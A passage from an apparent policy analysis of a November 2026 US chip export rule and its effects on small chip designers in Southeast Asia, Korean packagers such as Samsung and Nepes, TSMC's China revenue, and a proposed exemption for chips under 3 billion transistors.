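### Southeast Asia and South Korea after November 2026

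The November rule took effect only a few weeks ago, so most claims about its commercial effects are still predictions.

Singapore's response is one of the few recorded events. On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, its trade and digital development ministries said they were studying the details, asking affected companies about the potential impact and talking to US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). They did not name a company that had lost an order.

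Small designers have the most reason to worry. 이 reports that the companies using the transistor count were mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status. In the five countries that BIS added in November, such a company now needs approval or a license even for a watch chip. A large company can assign a lawyer to get one, but a delay of a few months could use up much of the funding of a start-up with one product.

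Because of the exclusion for American-owned companies, an American company's design office in Penang can also receive chips that a Malaysian competitor in the same city cannot get without a license. This is awkward for Malaysia, which agreed in March 2025 to pay the British chip-design company Arm $250 million over ten years to help develop its own chip-design companies. Those companies do not yet have a compliance record, which is one of the things BIS looks for.

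Canaan is in a more awkward position because it started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. It can apply for approval if BIS accepts Singapore as its headquarters, but if BIS decides the company is still run from China, it cannot apply and every chip needs a license. Either way, Canaan can no longer rely on the transistor count, even though its product cannot run an AI model.

이's article describes a fear that South Korea will lose business but gives no example of a canceled order. Six of the 24 packagers on BIS's list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Their attestations used to help any unlisted designer, but they no longer help designers in China, Southeast Asia's main chip centers and some other countries.

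The six are not equally exposed. Doosan Tesna mainly tests chips, so it could seldom have given a valid attestation. Steco and LB Semicon do much of their work on display drivers, which mostly use older processes that the presumption doesn't cover. Samsung has more to lose because it is also a foundry. Korean media reported in late 2025 that Canaan and MicroBT, another maker of mining machines, had ordered chips on Samsung's 2-nanometer process, where Samsung badly needed customers. Orders like these could suffer if BIS is slow with licenses.

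Korean packagers might make up some of the lost business with work from approved designers, who can use any packager, and from licensed chips, which also need packaging. But they have certainly lost an advantage over packagers that are not on the list.

### Whether customers are moving to Chinese suppliers

The industry's broadest objection is the Semiconductor Industry Association's claim that recent US export rules were causing many customers around the world to turn to non-US chip suppliers. The association gave no figures, and it was referring to US chip controls in general, not the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It also did not say that the business was going to China. When it discussed packagers specifically, it warned that "foreign" ones would take the work of American companies' overseas subsidiaries.

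The January 2025 rule probably took packaging work away from Chinese companies at first. A Chinese designer that kept using TSMC had to move the packaging of its advanced chips from JCET and Tongfu to a company such as Taiwan's ASE. Chinese packagers gain only if the designer moves its wafer production entirely from TSMC to a Chinese foundry.

Whether a designer can do that depends on the chip. Xiaomi cannot get a 3-nanometer phone processor from SMIC, and SMIC's limited capacity for its best processes goes largely to Huawei. The designer of a 16-nanometer chip can rework the layout for SMIC's 14-nanometer process, or redesign the chip for a planar 28-nanometer process, which the presumption does not cover and which several Chinese foundries offer. The 28-nanometer version will be larger and use more power, but that may be acceptable for some cameras and home appliances.

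Customers in China accounted for 9% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2024, 7% in the first quarter of 2025 and 9% again in the second. In dollars, sales to them fell from about $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, then rose to about $2.7 billion. This pattern fits a disruption of a few months better than a lasting loss of customers. The evidence is weak, however, because the figures include older processes that the rule does not touch, phone companies always order less early in the year, and TSMC had already stopped making some AI chips for China in November 2024.

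The November 2026 rule gives Chinese designers a much stronger reason to leave TSMC. Under the January 2025 rule, a company with a small chip could stay with TSMC by changing its packager. Now the company needs a US license, and no published policy suits an ordinary phone or camera chip. A careful company would at least begin a second design for a Chinese foundry, even if it expected to get the license. China's government has for years encouraged companies to buy domestic chips, so it will be hard to tell how much of any shift to Chinese foundries is due to the rule.

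### Whether the burden is worth it

The January 2025 rule seems worth the disruption it caused. TSMC's work for Sophgo apparently gave Huawei more than a year's supply of dies. By comparison, most designers of small chips had to send a datasheet or find an approved packager, and the worst of the disruption was probably over within months. BIS could have reduced the disruption by giving companies three months' notice instead of two weeks, which would have covered wafers already in production. But it would also have given anyone planning another diversion three months to finish it.

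The argument for the November 2026 change is weaker. It closes a gap that lets specialized AI chips pass the transistor test, but no public case shows anyone using that gap through a foundry. The change also burdens every unlisted designer in the affected countries, including those whose chips could not run a large AI model.

A small-chip exemption would now do more good than when the association proposed it. A threshold of ten billion transistors is too high, but BIS could choose a lower one. AMD's MI455X has a TPP of about 500 per billion transistors, the highest ratio among the leading AI chips compared earlier. At that ratio, a package with 3 billion transistors would have a TPP of 1,500, below the 1,600 at which 3A090.a begins to apply. BIS could exempt packages with fewer than 3 billion transistors, as long as a foundry or approved packager packaged them and confirmed the count.

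This would free many watch, sensor and camera chips and some mining chips. It would not help Xiaomi, whose phone processor has six times as many transistors. For chips of that size, BIS would have to look at performance figures, which are already in the license application. If BIS published a policy of approving applications for chips with a TPP of a few hundred, Chinese phone companies would have less reason to start redesigning their chips for SMIC.
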